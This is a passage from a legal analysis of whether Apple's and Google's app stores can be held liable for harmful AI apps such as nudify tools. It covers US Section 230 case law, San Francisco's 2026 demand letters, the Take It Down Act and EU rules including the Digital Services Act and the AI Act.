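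Most of the important app store cases have come before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. By EPIC's account, the court applies Section 230 only when a claim would impose a duty to monitor and remove other people's content and that duty comes from the company's role as a publisher. EPIC supports the plaintiffs in the casino cases, so the stores would probably describe the test more broadly.

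### Does reviewing an app weaken the protection?

In *Diep v. Apple*, two people sued Apple over Toast Plus, a fake cryptocurrency app they had downloaded from its store. One had lost about $5,000 and the other about $500,000 (Goldman 2024, *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230*). They blamed Apple for approving the app and for telling customers that its store was safe and trustworthy.

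In March 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred five of the claims against Apple over Toast Plus, so reviewing the app didn't make Apple responsible for it. But the court allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite three consumer protection claims, according to Communications Litigation Today's *9th Circuit Panel Remands 'Toast Plus' Consumer Protection Claims vs. Apple* (2024). The judges reasoned in *Diep v. Apple* (2024) that those claims concerned Apple's own statements about its store and review process, rather than information provided by someone else.

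Apple's terms of use didn't help it with those claims. The panel held that Apple "cannot disclaim liability for its own false, misleading, or fraudulent statements", as Courthouse News reported. But the plaintiffs won only another chance to make their case, and the decision isn't binding precedent.

A more recent case shows how uncertain this route is. In autumn 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of falsely advertising its store as safe. The suit concerned apps for "pig butchering", a scam in which criminals gain a victim's trust before taking their money. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

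The two rulings may be compatible if a specific false statement counts as the store's own conduct, while a general complaint that the store wasn't safe amounts to blaming it for the apps. A plaintiff would then do better to challenge a claim that can be checked. If Apple falsely advertised that it tested every image app for nudity, a victim who relied on that claim would have a stronger case than one who relied on the word "safe". The classmate couldn't easily use this argument, because she hadn't chosen the app.

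### Does taking a commission weaken it?

Customers have also sued Apple, Google and Meta over social casino apps, which they say are illegal gambling under various state laws. The companies reply that they offer the same payment service to all apps and that other people made the games. The plaintiffs say they are suing the companies for selling illegal products, not for publishing anything.

Judge Edward Davila accepted the plaintiffs' argument in autumn 2025 and refused to dismiss the cases. According to Tech Digest, he held that Section 230 doesn't apply to processing payments. He also allowed an immediate appeal. The parties filed their main briefs between April and July 2026, and no decision is known.

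This appeal matters a great deal for AI apps because many of them sell subscriptions through the store. If the plaintiffs win, a victim could argue that Apple sold access to an illegal image generator. That argument would help her less if the harm came from an equally harmful free app funded by advertising.

The stores can reasonably object that Apple would have to find out which apps are illegal to avoid taking payments for them, and that this looks much like the monitoring duty that Section 230 rules out. The plaintiffs can answer that Apple could stop selling an app's subscriptions without removing the app. That answer works better for apps Apple already knows about than for the thousands it hasn't examined closely.

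In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less valuable to the companies it protects when it held, in another case, that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a ruling that denied it the protection. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not as immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services large and small would face long and costly lawsuits before they could get the cases dismissed. The casino appeal should survive, because Davila specifically permitted it. But a store in a future case may have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 applies.

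### Does promoting an app weaken it?

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* that recommending users' discussion groups was part of publishing them. In 2024 the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that an algorithm's choice of videos could be TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

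A victim of a nudify app could argue that Apple itself recommended the app through its search suggestions and ads. This argument would be harder to make in California than in Pennsylvania. It would be stronger if Apple's staff had chosen the app for a featured list than if the app had merely appeared in alphabetical order. Because Apple earns money from the ads, a plaintiff might also combine this argument with the one about payments.

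### Is a model's answer someone else's content?

Section 230 protects a service only from claims about information that "another information content provider" supplied. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The model provider trained the model that generates an app's answers, and the app's developer has often given the model instructions, so both may be partly responsible for the answers. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, has said that it doesn't cover the output of generative AI.

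The opposite argument is that a chatbot resembles a search engine, because the user asks the question and the model draws on text that other people wrote. The comparison fits a chatbot that quotes a web page better than an image generator that makes a new picture. Whichever argument prevails, the developer faces more legal risk than the store.

The store can accept that the output is new and still argue that someone else created it. In the classmate's case, the boy, the developer and the model provider may all have contributed to the picture, but Apple didn't. Uncertainty about AI output therefore widens the gap in legal risk between developers and stores, because a court that denied developers the shield would still leave Apple protected from the same claims.

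Apple and Google lose this advantage when their own models generate the content. If an app uses Apple's on-device model or Google's Gemini, the store owner may also be the model provider. A victim could then sue the company for helping to create the output, even if she could not sue it for listing the app.

### San Francisco's demand

In July 2026 San Francisco tested the payment argument on AI apps. The city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. Developers advertised the apps mainly as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that the apps could make fake nudes of real people, according to TechSpot.

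Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, processing their payments and keeping a share. He also told them to "sever" their business relationships with the developers (Tsai, *San Francisco Demands Removal of Nudify Apps*, 2026). The letters gave the companies 28 days to comply. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) stresses that this legal theory concerns payments, not content moderation.

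The theory closely matches a California law, AB 621, in force since January 2026. The law extended liability for sexual deepfakes to people who knowingly help others make or distribute them, and it lets public prosecutors sue. It presumes that a company is helping knowingly if the company keeps serving a deepfake pornography business for 30 days after receiving evidence about it. A letter that identifies the apps can therefore strengthen a later lawsuit, even if the recipient ignores it.

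Apple removed several apps that month, and San Francisco isn't known to have sued either store. Chiu had already sued the makers of such tools, starting with an August 2024 lawsuit against the operators of 16 websites (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Suing the stores would be legally riskier. Apple could argue that an order to remove apps treats it as a publisher, and Chiu would probably have to rely on the same reasoning as the casino plaintiffs.

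Other officials may also take legal action against the two companies. In May 2026, 55 civil society groups, including EPIC, asked state attorneys general to do so over nudify apps. A ruling for the casino plaintiffs would make such cases easier to bring in the western states.

### Does the Take It Down Act reach the stores?

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images of an identifiable person, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required certain platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

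The removal duty applies mainly to services that "primarily" provide a forum for user-generated content. The Act's examples of such content include games, images and videos, so a store where developers upload games and other apps is arguably such a forum. But it is at least as natural to regard the apps as products on sale, because developers are the store's business suppliers.

Even on the broader reading, the Act would give the classmate little help against Apple. She can ask a platform to take down a picture, but the store hosts the face-swap app, not the picture it made. Her request should go to the service that runs the group chat, if the Act covers that service. Apple might have to act if a developer put a fake nude of her in the app's screenshots or in an ad, but the Act doesn't require a store to remove a tool because of what users could make with it.

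### What must the stores do in the EU?

Liability depends more on knowledge under EU law than under Section 230. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content generally isn't liable for it while it doesn't know the content is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to keep this protection. The Act doesn't require general monitoring, and voluntary checks made in good faith don't by themselves remove the protection (Articles 6 to 8).

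A notice from a user or an authority can establish knowledge, but only if a careful company could recognize the illegality without detailed legal analysis (Article 16). A notice about a working nudify app advertised with pictures of real women might meet that test. The Berlin commissioner's notice about DeepSeek was less likely to meet it, because it depended on a disputed point of data protection law.

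Promoting an app can also affect a store's liability. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's highest court held that a marketplace could lose its protection by optimizing or promoting particular offers, since that gives it an active role. The case applied an earlier law, but the exemption was similar, so a victim could cite the ruling against a store that had advertised a nudify app.

Apple's and Google's stores also have duties that don't depend on a notice. They must obtain identifying details from traders, which could help the classmate find the developer. If they discover that a trader sold something illegal, they must inform customers who bought it in the previous six months and whose contact details they have. As very large platforms, both stores must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In October 2025 the Commission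 asked both companies how they manage the risk of users downloading nudify apps.

It is less clear whether a store is a "distributor" under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines this as a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available on the EU market. There are good arguments on both sides:

- **A store is a distributor.** It supplies apps commercially, and the definition has no express exception for online stores. Apple signs the apps it distributes, and its agreement appoints it as the developer's "legal agent and/or commissionaire". A commissionaire sells in its own name on another's behalf, which is close to the ordinary work of a distributor.
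- **A store is an intermediary.** EU product safety law treats online marketplaces separately from distributors, and the AI Act preserves the Digital Services Act's rules on intermediaries' liability. With a wrapper app, the store also doesn't deliver the AI model itself.

The second reading seems somewhat stronger for wrapper apps, but the first is plausible when the model is inside the app that Apple delivers. Even a distributor would have duties only for high-risk systems. It would have to check for the CE mark and the required documents, and refuse to supply a system it had reason to think didn't comply. Like China's licence check, this would mean verifying the developer's paperwork, not testing the model. A tutoring app that only explains fractions probably isn't high-risk, but one that schools use to grade pupils would be. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties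 for such uses until December 2027.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter more to injured users. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A store could be liable for a defective app if the store led an average consumer to believe it supplied the app itself, and then failed to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. Apple and Google can largely avoid this liability by clearly displaying the developer's name and keeping the developer's details on file.

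### Would a store that wanted only protection review apps?

If Apple wanted only to avoid liability, it isn't obvious that it would employ so many reviewers. Reviewing more thoroughly affects a store's legal position in several ways:

| Legal question | Likely effect of more thorough review |
|---|---|
| US claims over listing a harmful app | Little, because Section 230 covers the decision to list it |
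| US claims that the store misdescribed its review | Less risk if review matches the advertising |
| US claims of knowingly helping an illegal business | More risk if reviewers find a problem and the store keeps selling the app |
| Protection for hosts in the EU | Checking is safe, but the store must act on what it finds |
| Google's indemnity from developers | Careful review makes negligence harder to allege; ignoring a finding makes it easier |

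Suppose an Apple reviewer asks an image app to undress the person in a test picture, and it does. Apple can then no longer deny knowing that the app does this. Rejecting the app prevents harm and leaves Apple with little legal risk. If Apple approves it anyway, perhaps because the developer has promised a better filter, the reviewer's notes could become evidence against Apple.

A store concerned only with liability would therefore avoid testing what models produce and would advertise its review modestly. Apple doesn't require developers to test their models, but it advertises the safety of its store, which led to the claims that survived in *Diep*. It also judged some of xAI's changes to Grok inadequate, which a store avoiding knowledge would not have done. Google's repeated tests of AI apps fit the liability explanation even less well, since each test may give Google knowledge it must then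 act on.

Not knowing about harmful apps also protects the stores less than it once did. Anyone can test a listed app and send the results to the store, as San Francisco's investigators did. In the EU, Apple and Google could be fined for deliberately failing to look for serious risks. So the law gives both companies some reason to test the apps most likely to cause serious harm, but much less reason to look for the occasional bad answer from an ordinary chatbot.
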